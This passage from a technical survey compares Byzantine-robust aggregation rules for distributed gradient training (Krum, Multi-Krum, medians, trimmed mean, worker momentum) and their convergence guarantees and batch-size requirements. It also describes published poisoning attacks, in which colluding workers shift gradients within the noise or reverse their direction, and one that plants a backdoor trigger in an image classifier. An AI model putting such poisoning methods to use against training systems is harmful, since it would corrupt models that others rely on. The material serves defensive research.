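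El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2019) stated in *Fast and Secure Distributed Learning in High Dimension* that, without Byzantine workers, Multi-Krum converges at about m/n times the speed of averaging. While noise limits progress, the number of steps needed is inversely proportional to the number of gradients in each average, which is m for Multi-Krum and n for plain averaging. Their analysis allows m up to n − f − 2. With 39 workers and f = 9, m can be 28, which gives 72% of the speed of averaging, while Krum, which uses a single gradient, reaches less than 3%. For a data centre where about 1% of machines fail each day, they suggest setting f to 1% of n. With 100 workers, f is then 1 and Multi-Krum keeps 97% of the speed.

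The ratio m/n reflects the number of training steps but not the time the server spends computing distances. In *AGGREGATHOR* (2019), Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues measured the total overhead of an implementation on Google's TensorFlow software. With no attack, Multi-Krum added 19% compared with ordinary TensorFlow, and Bulyan, a stricter rule built on Multi-Krum, added 43%.

El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui published a proof in 2019 that Multi-Krum is (α, f)-resilient, and Damaskinos and colleagues relied on it. They argued that each selected vector lies, on average, in a cone around the true gradient, so the average of the selected vectors does too. But to bound the worst of the m selected vectors, El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui used inequalities that hold only for the vector with the lowest score. The constant in their stated result is also smaller than the one they derived in the proof. In 2026,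 Bareilles and colleagues wrote that they knew of no proof that Multi-Krum is robust, and gave one for every m up to n − f and any f below n/2.

The upper bound on κ for Multi-Krum is the same as Krum's for small m, then decreases once m exceeds about 17% of n when f is a tiny fraction of n. It is lowest at m = n − f. With 39 workers and f = 9, this minimum is 5.2, compared with 8.3 for Krum. The lower bound for Multi-Krum is 1.7, about the same as Krum's. Since the two ranges overlap, the theory does not yet prove that Multi-Krum is more robust, although it certainly discards fewer gradients.

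### Working one coordinate at a time

Other rules treat each coordinate separately, without computing distances between whole vectors. The coordinate-wise median returns the median of the n received values in each coordinate. The trimmed mean discards the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the remaining n − 2f. Mean-around-median averages the n − f values closest to the median in each coordinate.

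The proof for the median is much shorter than Krum's. If fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine, the median in each coordinate lies between two honest values, so its squared error is at most the sum of the honest workers' squared errors in that coordinate. Adding up the coordinates gives an expected squared error of at most (n − f)·s². *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* therefore gives the median a noise constant of √(n − f). The square of this constant is 5, 9 and 30 in the three examples, compared with 54, 36 and 334 in the original Krum proof. For mean-around-median, the same paper proved a constant of √(10(n − f)).

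The coordinate-wise median can return a vector unlike any of the honest ones when they differ a lot. Suppose three honest workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each coordinate has two zeros and a one, so the median is (0, 0, 0) and the model does not change, even though no one has attacked it. The average would have been (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A parameter can similarly go without an update in any round where only a minority of workers have a nonzero gradient for it.

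### The geometric median and the tightest group

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the received vectors. For a model with one parameter, it is the ordinary median. The average minimizes the total squared distance instead, so a vector's pull on it grows with distance, and one remote vector can drag it. Each vector pulls on the geometric median with the same force at any distance, so an honest majority can outweigh the attackers. The geometric median has no formula, so the server has to approximate it iteratively. The fastest known algorithms take time nearly proportional to nd, with an extra factor that depends on the accuracy required.

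Minimum-diameter averaging considers every subset of n − f received vectors, finds the one whose two farthest members are closest together, and returns its average. Blanchard and colleagues considered such a search in 2017 but rejected it because the number of subsets grows exponentially. There are only 21 subsets with seven workers and f = 2, but about 212 million with 39 workers and f = 9, and the server would have to search through them at every step. El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who used the rule in their system without a trusted server, argue that the extra computation matters little because the network is the slowest part of distributed training. Their argument is reasonable for small clusters or for one or two suspected workers.

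In return, the rule makes good use of the honest gradients. El-Mhamdi and colleagues require the true gradient to be longer than 2f/(n − f) times the noise, a factor of only 0.6 for 39 workers and f = 9. In their experiments with a batch size of 100 and one Byzantine worker, this requirement held while Multi-Krum's did not. The constant looks optimistic, though, because their guarantee for the output depends on the largest distance between any two honest vectors, and even a typical pair is about 1.4·s apart.

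The rules respond differently to the two attacks in the seven-worker example:

| Rule | Both attackers send 10 | Both attackers send 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.57 | 1.06 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 5 | 1.0 | 1.14 |
| Median or geometric median | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 1.0 | 1.14 |

The honest workers' average is 1.0. Every robust rule has a far smaller error than averaging under the crude attack, but averaging has the smallest error under the subtle one.

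### Comparing the guarantees

Farhadkhani and colleagues compared most of these rules using a resilience coefficient, λ. The distance between a rule's output and the mean of the honest vectors is at most λ times the largest distance between two honest vectors. They proved that no rule can have a λ below f/(n − f). In the table, Δ is the smaller of 2√(n − f) and √d, so for any large model it is 2√(n − f). The last two columns give λ for 39 workers.

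| Rule | n must exceed | Time, in order of | Proven λ | f = 9 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum (a variant) | 2f (original: 2f + 2) | n²d | 1 + √((n − f)/(n − 2f)) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | 2f | n²d | √(κ/2) | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2f | nd | Δ · n/(2(n − f)) | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 2f | nd log n | Δ · f/(n − f) | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Mean-around-median | 2f | nd | Δ · 2f/(n − f) | 6.6 | 0.6 |
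| Geometric median | 2f | nd, times a factor for accuracy | 1 + (n − f)/√(n(n − 2f)) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 2f | n²d, plus the number of subsets | 2f/(n − f) | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Lower limit for any rule | | | f/(n − f) | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Farhadkhani and colleagues did not analyse Multi-Krum, so its row is converted from the κ of Bareilles and colleagues. The conversion uses the fact that the average squared distance of points from their mean is at most half the largest squared distance between any two of them.

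When f falls from 9 to 1, the guarantees for minimum-diameter averaging, the trimmed mean and mean-around-median improve about tenfold, while those for Krum, the median and the geometric median barely change. The last three rules do not return the average even when every worker is honest, so reducing f cannot eliminate their error. An operator who expects few faults would do better with a rule that becomes plain averaging as f approaches zero. Multi-Krum with m = n − f also does this, although its proven bound at f = 0 is still κ = 1, while its true error is zero.

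All these numbers are upper bounds, so a rule with a larger λ may still perform better in practice. The results also depend on how error is measured. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) compares a rule's error with the size of the region in which the honest workers' geometric median could lie, and finds that this ratio is unbounded for Krum and Multi-Krum. The proof uses a case in which the Byzantine workers send nothing. The server then receives only honest vectors, so the region shrinks to a single point and any nonzero error makes the ratio infinite. The result confirms that Krum does not compute the geometric median, but it does not show how far Krum's output is from it.

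### The early experiments

Blanchard and colleagues' 2017 experiments were small even for their time. According to the paper's published reviews, the tasks were recognising handwritten digits from MNIST, a set of 60,000 images, and detecting spam in 4,601 emails. In one test, a third of the workers were Byzantine and each honest worker used a mini-batch of only three examples, a choice that one reviewer found arbitrary. Another test measured how far the extra error from using Krum falls with larger batches, but it reported the error after 500 rounds. The reviewer pointed out that at a batch size of 100 this is 50,000 examples, less than one pass through the MNIST images, so the result is little guide to how the finished model would perform. The paper tested Multi-Krum only with m = n − f, which assumes that the operator knows the number of attackers.

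A year later, *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* compared the rules on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, using 20 workers and repeating each run ten times. Without attackers, Multi-Krum, the geometric median and mean-around-median trained as well as averaging did. The coordinate-wise median was slightly slower, and Krum was among the slowest. When six of the 20 workers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 200 in every coordinate, averaging failed. The geometric median and mean-around-median trained as well as they had without attackers. Krum was again among the worst of the alternatives to averaging, though the gaps between them were small. Vectors of that size are easy to reject, so the test is weak evidence of how the rules handle attackers who try to blend in.

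Bareilles and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 in which Multi-Krum is more robust than plain Krum and trains models faster, and note that some papers now test only Multi-Krum. Flower, an open-source framework for training models across many devices, still includes plain Krum, implemented as a special case of Multi-Krum (*Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.krum*).

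## How large the gradient must be compared with its noise

Krum's guarantee requires the true gradient g to satisfy the noise condition

η · s < ‖g‖

Here s is the noise in one honest worker's gradient, so adding workers does not reduce it. Averaging over a batch of b examples divides s² by b, and the condition therefore sets a minimum batch size for every worker.

### The constant for each rule

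Other rules have conditions of the same form, but √(n − f) replaces η for the coordinate-wise median, and √κ replaces it for the Krum variant that Bareilles and colleagues analysed. For minimum-diameter averaging, *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) gives √8 · f/(n − f), which is √2 times the constant that El-Mhamdi and colleagues used. Bulyan has the same constant as Krum and needs at least 4f + 3 workers. All these conditions, like Krum's, are sufficient but not necessary.

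### More parameters and a shrinking gradient

Suppose the noise in each of the d coordinates has standard deviation σ. The variances add up over the coordinates, so s = √d · σ. With a million parameters, s is 1,000σ, and with 100 billion it is about 316,000σ. By this calculation, the condition seems almost impossible to meet for a very large model.

Like the total noise variance, ‖g‖² is a sum over all d coordinates. If the true gradient has a typical size μ in each one, its length is √d · μ, and d cancels from the ratio of noise to gradient length. Extra parameters make the condition harder to meet only if they add proportionally more noise than signal. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, predicted that this ratio would not depend strongly on model size itself. In their experiments, better-performing models eventually had more noise relative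 to gradient length, apparently because they reached a lower loss.

The stage of training matters more, because the true gradient shrinks as training approaches a stationary point. McCandlish and colleagues studied eight tasks, from digit recognition to the video game Dota 2, and found that the noise grows relative to the gradient during training. A batch that satisfies the condition at the start may therefore be far too small near the end.

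### From noise to batch size

McCandlish and colleagues express the noise as a batch size, the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form, this is the variance of a single example's gradient, summed over all coordinates, divided by ‖g‖². At a batch size equal to the noise scale, the noise is exactly as long as the gradient. For a batch of b examples,

s²/‖g‖² = (noise scale)/b,

so the noise condition becomes

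b > η² × (noise scale).

The batch sizes that follow are arithmetic from these formulas, not figures from either paper. With eleven workers, two of them Byzantine, η² is about 36. Each worker then needs a batch of more than 36 noise scales, and the eleven together need about 400. The other rules need less:

| Rule | Squared constant | Per worker, n = 11, f = 2 | All 11 workers | Per worker, n = 39, f = 9 | All 39 workers |
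|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, 2017 proof | η² | 36 | 400 | 334 | 13,000 |
| Krum variant, later proof | 5.83 · (n − f)/(n − 2f) | 7.5 | 82 | 8.3 | 325 |
| Coordinate-wise median | n − f | 9 | 99 | 30 | 1,170 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 8f²/(n − f)² | 0.4 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 28 |

The table gives all batch sizes in units of the noise scale. If f is a fixed fraction of n, the total batch size for Krum eventually grows like n³ under the 2017 proof but only like n under the later one. Much of the batch size that Krum appears to need is therefore due to the looseness of the 2017 proof.

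An operator can estimate the noise scale with little computation. The average squared length of a mini-batch gradient is ‖g‖² plus the variance for one example divided by the batch size, so measuring it at two batch sizes is enough to solve for both ‖g‖² and the variance. If the average is 10 for single examples and 1.14 for batches of 64, the variance is 9, ‖g‖² is 1, and the noise scale is 9. Ordinary distributed training already produces gradients at two batch sizes, one worker's and the whole system's. But with Byzantine workers, a false gradient can corrupt the estimate as easily as it corrupts the average, so the operator would have to take the measurements on trusted machines and repeat them as training proceeds.

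### Why batches far beyond the noise scale waste computation

A less noisy gradient permits a larger step, but only up to a point. Even with the exact gradient, the curvature of the loss limits how far one step can usefully go. McCandlish and colleagues approximated the loss by a quadratic function around the current parameters and chose the best step size for each batch size. The expected improvement from one step is then

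(largest possible improvement) / (1 + noise scale/batch size).

The noise scale in this formula accounts for the loss's curvature. It equals the simpler ratio if the loss curves equally in all directions. McCandlish and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic, but in their experiments the two versions usually differed only by a small factor.

A batch equal to the noise scale achieves half the largest possible improvement, a batch ten times the noise scale achieves 91%, and a batch 400 times the noise scale achieves 99.75%. Over a whole run, if the batch is r times the noise scale, the number of steps is (1 + 1/r) times its minimum and the number of examples is (1 + r) times its minimum. At r = 1, both are twice their minimum. Raising r from 1 to 400 roughly halves the number of steps but takes about 200 times as many examples.

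McCandlish and colleagues estimate a useful batch size in the tens of thousands for ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million training photographs. Even if the noise scale were only 10,000, each of the eleven workers running Krum would have to process more than 360,000 photographs at every step, over a quarter of the collection.

Suppose instead that the operator chooses a total batch size of one noise scale, for a good balance between training time and computation. Each of eleven workers then processes an eleventh of the batch, and the true gradient is only 0.3 times as long as the noise in a worker's gradient. The 2017 proof for Krum requires it to be 6 times as long. Minimum-diameter averaging has a much weaker requirement, which this batch size meets with one Byzantine worker if there are at least ten workers in total, and with two if there are at least 36. The conflict between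 resilience and efficiency is therefore mild for one or two Byzantine workers in a large cluster, but severe when a sizeable fraction of the workers may be Byzantine.

### Batch sizes in language-model training

Language models make it possible to check how far this theory applies to large systems. They are trained on batches of millions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Beyond what is called the critical batch size, larger batches no longer reduce the number of training steps nearly proportionally.

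Zhang, Morwani and colleagues found in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of data. They trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and counted the steps each took to reach a given loss. They defined the critical batch size as the batch size at which training takes 20% more steps than under perfect scaling. When model and data grew together, the critical batch size rose as the model size to the power 0.47, so doubling both raised it by 39%. With the amount of data fixed, the exponent was only 0.087, so doubling the model size raised it by 6%.

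*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses this result to estimate the critical batch size, in tokens, as 22.91 · D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. Its experiments keep the batch at least 20% below that value. For 500 billion training tokens, the formula gives a critical batch size of about 7 million tokens, although this is an extrapolation from much shorter runs.

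Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size more directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They continued training from saved checkpoints of OLMo, a family of openly released language models, trying several batch sizes from each checkpoint. After 2 billion tokens, they recorded the largest batch whose loss was no more than 0.01 above that of the smaller ones. For models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, this critical batch was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. This is about twice the figure from the formula, which is reasonable agreement given the different definitions.

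In the same experiments, Merrill and colleagues found that the noise scale of both models was several orders of magnitude below the critical batch size, which weakens the case for using it as a guide to efficiency. For the larger model, the two also followed different trends over training. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) therefore treats the noise scale as a useful intuition for where returns diminish, not as an exact estimator.

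One reason may be that the theory of McCandlish and colleagues assumes plain SGD, whereas language models are usually trained with Adam, which rescales each gradient coordinate according to its recent size. A few coordinates with large, steady gradients can keep the noise scale small even if most coordinates are mostly noise. Adam magnifies those noisy coordinates, so a larger batch can still help even when the noise scale predicts that it won't.

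This discrepancy makes the noise condition easier to meet, because the minimum batch depends on the noise scale, which is small. The large critical batch also means that the extra examples are not wasted. With eleven workers, the condition for Krum holds if the noise scale is less than 1/400 of the total batch. At OLMo's critical batch, the noise scale must be below about 10 documents, and a gap of several orders of magnitude could well make it that small. With 39 workers, the 2017 proof requires a noise scale below a third of a document, but the later proof for the Krum variant allows up to about 13 documents.

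Robust aggregation may therefore fit within efficient batch sizes for language models, contrary to what the 2018 theory suggests. The evidence is still indirect, because Merrill and colleagues measured only two models from one family, without any Byzantine workers. Some of their noise estimates were also so uncertain that a quantity that cannot be negative came out negative. Adam weakens what the condition guarantees, because a rule's output can be close to g overall but badly wrong in many small coordinates, and Adam then enlarges these errors.

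A larger model also does not justify a much larger batch unless it trains on more data. Dividing a fixed total batch among more workers makes each worker's gradient noisier, so the noise condition is easier to meet with a few workers that have many chips each than with many small workers.

### How often the condition holds

Multi-Krum's condition did not hold even in the small experiments of El-Mhamdi and colleagues. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault say in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* that the main weakness of existing defences is that they need the noise to be small relative to the gradient's length. By then, two attacks had often prevented models from fitting even their training data. The paper's remedy is to have each worker compute momentum, a running average of past gradients.

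However, training can also succeed where the condition fails. Guerraoui and colleagues trained small image classifiers in 2,295 runs, most of them under attack and all with extra noise for privacy. Some runs reached reasonable accuracy even when a relaxed version of the condition did not hold. The researchers suggest that the condition may be stricter than necessary, or that known attacks may be weaker than the worst possible ones. The results are consistent with either explanation, but under the second, a better attack would break the same system.

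The paper's experiments without privacy noise showed little effect of batch size on accuracy under attack. Its theory also shows no benefit from larger batches, but it could not have shown one, because it bounds the variance of a mini-batch gradient by that of a single example without dividing by the batch size. The experiments are more informative, at least for small image classifiers, and suggest that the minimum batch sizes in the table are much larger than such tasks need against known attacks.

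### Noise added for privacy

Privacy protection is the clearest case in which noise grows with the number of parameters while the gradient does not. A gradient can reveal information about the examples used to compute it. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for limiting such leaks. To meet it, each worker clips every example's gradient to a length of at most C, then adds random noise to the average. If the noise has standard deviation τ in each coordinate, it adds dτ² to s², while the true gradient is never longer than C.

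Guerraoui and colleagues proved that no aggregation rule with a positive constant can then satisfy the noise condition everywhere. The gradient of a smooth loss changes gradually, so for any given length, there is a region around every stationary point where the gradient is shorter than that. The added noise is just as large in this region as elsewhere, so the condition fails there. This happens even when a model fits every example perfectly, because the added noise does not come from the data.

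The paper's formula for τ shows how large the problem is for its network of 79,510 parameters, with 15 workers, three of them Byzantine, and the 60,000 MNIST images. At the weakest privacy setting and a batch size of 50, the noise condition for minimum-diameter averaging requires a gradient longer than about 4.3C. Clipping limits gradients to length C, so the condition fails at every point of the run. With a batch size of 1,500, it can hold where the gradient is longer than about 0.47C. These values leave out ordinary sampling noise and the momentum that the paper's workers used, and minimum-diameter averaging has the smallest constant in the table. At the same privacy setting and clipping limit, a network of a billion parameters would multiply the required length by 112.

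To recover some guarantee, Guerraoui and colleagues require the condition only where the gradient is longer than a threshold ρ. Training then reaches a point where the expected squared gradient length is at most the larger of ρ² and a term that shrinks like (log T)/√T after T steps. The smallest possible ρ² is proportional to d, rises with stronger privacy, and falls as the batch and the data set grow.

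The experiments also required larger batches. Under all but the weakest attacks, workers needed batches of at least 1,000 to match the accuracy that private training reached with about 50 when there were no attackers. In the hardest setting, with six attackers among 15 workers and the strongest privacy, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, stayed well below 60% even with batches of 1,500. Without privacy or attackers, the same network reaches 84 to 85%. Guerraoui and colleagues have since described (α, f)-resilience, in an added note, as a restrictive model for this question. Part of the conflict therefore comes from the criterion, but the need for larger batches in the experiments does not depend on it.

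### Gradients that are too large

The noise condition deals with gradients that are too short, but convergence proofs also need limits on how large gradients and their noise can become. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that two such assumptions are standard even without Byzantine workers. Bounded variance means that s never exceeds a fixed value, whatever the parameters are. Smoothness means that the gradient changes by at most a constant L times the distance the parameters move.

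A loss as simple as w⁴ violates the smoothness assumption. Its gradient is 4w³, and the gradient's rate of change, 12w², exceeds any fixed L once w is large enough. Neural network losses can also curve most sharply where the gradient is largest. The weaker assumption of (L₀, L₁)-smoothness allows a rate of change up to L₀ + L₁‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. The loss w⁴ satisfies this with L₀ = 12 and L₁ = 3.

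*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method for such losses. Workers send momentum instead of raw gradients, and the server combines the vectors with a robust rule, then divides the result by its length, so every step has the same length, set by the learning rate. Attackers can turn a step in the wrong direction but cannot make it longer, which matters most in steep regions, where a long step could move the parameters far away.

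The convergence theorem assumes that the noise has bounded variance, but it does not require the gradient to be large compared with that noise. After K steps, the smallest expected gradient length so far is at most a constant times K^(−1/4), plus a term that disappears when all honest workers draw on the same data. Noise affects only the constant, so it slows training but does not void the guarantee. Halving the K^(−1/4) term takes 16 times as many steps. The guarantee holds because the momentum averages over more past gradients in longer runs, about 1,000 in a run of a million steps.

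Bolatov and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with three Byzantine workers among 20, on an artificial fourth-power loss, and on a small character-level GPT model. It was more robust than momentum without the normalisation. The learning-rate schedule differed from the theorem's, and the models were tiny by current standards, so the experiments support the idea but do little to test the theory at scale.

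Bounded variance may be too strong an assumption. With heavy-tailed noise, very large gradients can occur often enough to make the variance infinite. Then s is also infinite, and no batch size satisfies the noise condition, because the average of finitely many such gradients still has infinite variance. The 2017 convergence theorem assumes even more, that moments up to the fourth are finite. Bolatov and colleagues outline how their proof could extend to infinite-variance noise if some moment of order between 1 and 2 is finite, but they do not carry out the extension.

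It is hard to tell from the OLMo measurements whether language models need this extension. Merrill and colleagues modelled their variance estimates with an exponential distribution, which is skewed but has finite moments of every order. They chose it because the estimates were positive. Their histograms omit the top and bottom 1% of values, where a heavy tail would show. Clipping every example's gradient, as in private training, makes all the moments finite however heavy the tail is. But the (α, f) analysis assumes that honest gradients average to the true gradient, and clipping breaks this assumption by shortening the largest ones.

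## Attacks hidden in the noise, and momentum as a defence

Byzantine workers can hide false vectors in the gradient noise. If a false vector is no farther from the others than honest vectors usually are, the server has no reason to reject it. The two attackers in the seven-worker example did this when they both sent 1.2, the highest honest value. This does little damage in one round, but two attacks published in 2019 showed how much damage it can do when repeated in every round.

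### A small shift in the same direction

A constant shift accumulates over many rounds, while honest noise largely cancels out. Suppose the noise in a model with one parameter has a standard deviation of 1, and attackers shift the rule's output by 0.2 in every round. Over 10,000 rounds, the shift adds up to 2,000, but the noise adds up to only about 100 in either direction, because the sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. As the parameter moves away from the minimum, the true gradient grows and opposes the shift, and training settles where the two cancel. If the loss curves only weakly, that point can be far from the minimum.

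*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) calculates how large such a shift can be. The colluding workers estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values in each coordinate. They don't need to see the honest gradients, because their own gradients come from the same data. They all send μ + zσ in every coordinate, choosing z so that a few honest values lie beyond theirs. Together with those few, the attackers form a majority, so the median falls on their value.

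With 24 attackers among 50 workers, the attack needs two honest values to lie beyond the attackers' value. The paper's formula gives z = 1.75, which 4% of values from a standard normal distribution exceed. This is slightly too high, because on average only about one of the 26 honest values would exceed it. A z of about 1.4 would leave two honest values beyond it. The experiments used a z of at most 1.5 to allow for errors in the estimates.

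The same vectors also defeat Krum. Two honest vectors are typically √2·s apart, where s is the gradient noise. A vector shifted by one standard deviation in every coordinate is also about √2·s from a typical honest vector, so distance does not distinguish it from an honest one. If the attackers all send identical copies of it, the distance between the copies is zero, which lowers their Krum scores. With ten attackers among 51 workers, each corrupt vector has a score of about 60s², compared with 78s² for an honest one, and Krum selects the vector with the lowest score.

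Baruch and colleagues tested this case on CIFAR-10, using a network of about a million parameters and a shift of one standard deviation. They report drops in accuracy as percentages, which must be relative because a model with 59.6% accuracy cannot lose 66 percentage points. The last column is calculated on that basis.

| Aggregation rule | Relative drop in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
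| Averaging, no attack | | 59.6% |
| Averaging | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean (a variant) | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

In a separate run, every worker shifted its values by one standard deviation and the server averaged them. The model reached 20.9% accuracy, about the same as under Krum, which suggests that Krum selected a corrupt vector in nearly every round. With only 5% of the workers corrupt, Krum still lost a third of its accuracy. Bulyan did badly because it uses Krum to select a subset of the vectors before trimming, and that selection can raise the attackers' share of the subset.

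Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the shift to a fifth of a standard deviation. But it is no defence, since the attackers could have one worker send a huge vector instead.

Even smaller shifts can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a chosen answer to marked inputs. Twelve of the 51 workers, limited to shifts of 0.2 standard deviations, trained the CIFAR-10 model to assign a particular label to images with a bright square in one corner. With Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean, the model gave that label to between 81% and 95% of marked images, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell only to between 52% and 56%. With averaging, it gave the label to 7% of marked images, but in an MNIST test with a larger shift, the backdoor worked every time.

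### An output that points the wrong way

Xie and colleagues designed an attack on the direction of the aggregation rule's output. The attackers compute the average of the honest gradients, reverse it, multiply it by a number ε and all send the result. If the rule's output then has a negative inner product with the true gradient, the training step moves in a direction that increases the loss.

Attackers should use a large ε against the median. Suppose three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1, but the median of all five numbers is −0.1. When honest workers outnumber attackers by one, the attackers can always make the median return the lowest honest value. With 13 honest workers and 12 attackers, this value is on average at least 0.29 standard deviations below the true gradient, and about 1.7 below it if the noise is normally distributed.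 The median therefore has the wrong sign on average in any coordinate where the gradient is smaller than this gap.

Against Krum, ε should be small. In another example, six honest workers send values from 0 to 0.5, with an average of 0.22, and three attackers send −0.1. Each attacker has two neighbours at distance zero and two honest neighbours close by, so Krum returns −0.1. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum against reversed gradients in 2017, but they scaled the gradients up, which makes them easy to reject.

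Xie and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, starting the attack partway through training and repeating each experiment ten times. With 12 attackers, training with the median failed whenever ε was positive and stalled even when the attackers sent zeros. With 11 attackers, Krum failed for small ε and at ε = 1, but withstood ε = 10. These are nearly the largest numbers of attackers the rules allow, so the test is harsher in this respect than that of Baruch and colleagues.

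Their theorem about Krum does not contradict the 2017 proof, because the two assume different levels of noise. For example, with 39 workers, 18 attackers and ε = 1, the theorem holds if the honest gradients are far enough apart. For the same numbers of workers and attackers, the 2017 proof requires a gradient about 117 times as long as the noise, while the attack works only when the two are of similar length.

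### Why a rule needs memory

Both attacks succeeded against particular rules, but Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule is good enough if it uses only vectors from the current round. They constructed two training problems that have different solutions but can produce the same vectors.

In the first of two example problems, all workers are honest. At parameter value x, each worker sends x − 5 with probability 4% and x otherwise. The true gradient is x − 0.2, so the solution is x = 0.2. In the second problem, every honest worker sends x and the solution is x = 0. Up to 24% of the workers are Byzantine, and in each round as many of them send x − 5 as would have sent it in the first problem.

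A server that ignores the senders' names receives the same collection of numbers in both cases, so it must produce the same output, which must be wrong in at least one case. More rounds don't help, because every round is equally ambiguous.

A server that records which worker sent each value can tell the two problems apart. In the first problem, every worker sends the unusual value about once in 25 rounds. In the second, the Byzantine workers send it about once in six rounds and the other workers never send it. After 100 rounds, a given honest worker in the first problem has a less than 2% chance of never having sent it. If the Byzantine workers sent it only once in 25 rounds to avoid notice, they would shift the average by about a quarter as much.

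In general, if a fraction δ of the workers is Byzantine and the loss has curvature μ, the remaining error in the loss is at least of order δs²/μ. The theorem covers every rule whose output does not depend on which worker sent which gradient, including Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and both kinds of median. It assumes unbiased gradients with bounded variance and a smooth, strongly convex loss, so the bound holds even when the loss is well behaved.

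The theorem assumes that the number of Byzantine workers, δn, is at least 4(1 + log T) for a run of T rounds. With fewer, the unusual value would sometimes appear more often than the attackers could imitate. For a million rounds, the minimum is about 60 Byzantine workers, or about 250 workers in total if 24% are Byzantine, so the theorem does not apply to a cluster of seven.

The result is compatible with the 2017 convergence theorem because its noise condition fails in the first problem, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.98 at every x, including the solution. Mini-batch noise usually persists near the solution too, so the 2021 result is the better guide in practice.

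Memory helps only if the same workers stay Byzantine. If a different group could be Byzantine in each round, workers' identities would carry no information, and Karimireddy and colleagues note that the lower bound would then apply to every method. They suggest registering participants in advance so that attackers cannot change identities. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) deals with workers that switch between honest and Byzantine behaviour. A worker that has become honest may still send vectors affected by its earlier misbehaviour, so the paper's method limits the history it uses to an average of order log T rounds.

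### A running average from each worker

The server does not have to keep records on each worker to use this history. Each worker can supply it by sending momentum, a running average of its own gradients. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault had found in experiments that this helps against both attacks, and Karimireddy and colleagues supplied a convergence proof. One round works as follows:

1. The server sends the current parameters to all workers.
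2. Each honest worker computes a gradient gₜ on a new mini-batch.
3. It updates its momentum to mₜ = (1 − β)gₜ + βmₜ₋₁, where β is a number between 0 and 1. In the first round, the momentum is simply the gradient.
4. It sends mₜ to the server instead of gₜ.
5. The server applies a robust rule to the momentums and updates the parameters with the result.

Ordinary training often uses momentum too, but the server can compute it after averaging the gradients, since plain averaging gives the same result in either order. The order matters with a robust rule because momentum has to reduce the noise in each vector before the rule compares them.

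Expanding the formula shows how much the noise shrinks. After many rounds,

mₜ = (1 − β) · (gₜ + βgₜ₋₁ + β²gₜ₋₂ + …).

The noise in different rounds is independent, so the variances add up, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

(1 − β)² · (1 + β² + β⁴ + …) · s² = (1 − β)/(1 + β) · s².

With β = 0.9, the variance falls to 1/19 of its original value, and with β = 0.99 to 1/199. Without momentum, the second reduction would require a batch 199 times larger, but with momentum the worker computes no extra gradients. The typical distance between honest vectors becomes 14 times smaller, so attackers have less spread to hide in. A constant shift stands out more because averaging reduces the noise but not the shift.

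The cost is a bias, because most of the average consists of old gradients that workers computed at earlier parameter values. Suppose the gradient changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move, and each step has length at most D. A gradient from k rounds ago then differs from the current one by at most kLD. The average age of the gradients in the momentum is β/(1 − β) rounds, so the bias is at most

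LD · β/(1 − β).

With β = 0.9, the gradients averaged in the momentum have a weighted average age of nine rounds, so if the true gradient falls steadily by 0.1 per round, the momentum is 0.9 too high. With β = 0.99, the average age is 99 rounds.

Raising β therefore reduces noise but increases bias, and the learning rate γ determines how high β can be set. Karimireddy and colleagues set 1 − β = 8Lγ. Each step is γ times as long as the vector the server uses, so the bias is at most about an eighth of that vector's length, as long as recent steps were of similar size. The noise variance is about 4Lγs², so lowering the learning rate shrinks the noise toward zero without raising this limit on the bias.

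The 2017 theorem does not apply to this procedure, because it assumes that honest vectors equal the current gradient on average. The new proof allows for the bias and needs no noise condition. With uniform data and a suitable rule, the average squared length of the gradient over T rounds is, up to constants, at most

√(s²/T · (1/n + δ)).

This tends to zero as T grows. Without Byzantine workers it has the same form as the usual rate for SGD. With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, 1/n + δ is 0.24 instead of 0.04, so the same accuracy takes about six times as many rounds if the constants are equal. Adding more workers at the same δ barely helps once n is much larger than 1/δ.

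### Centered clipping

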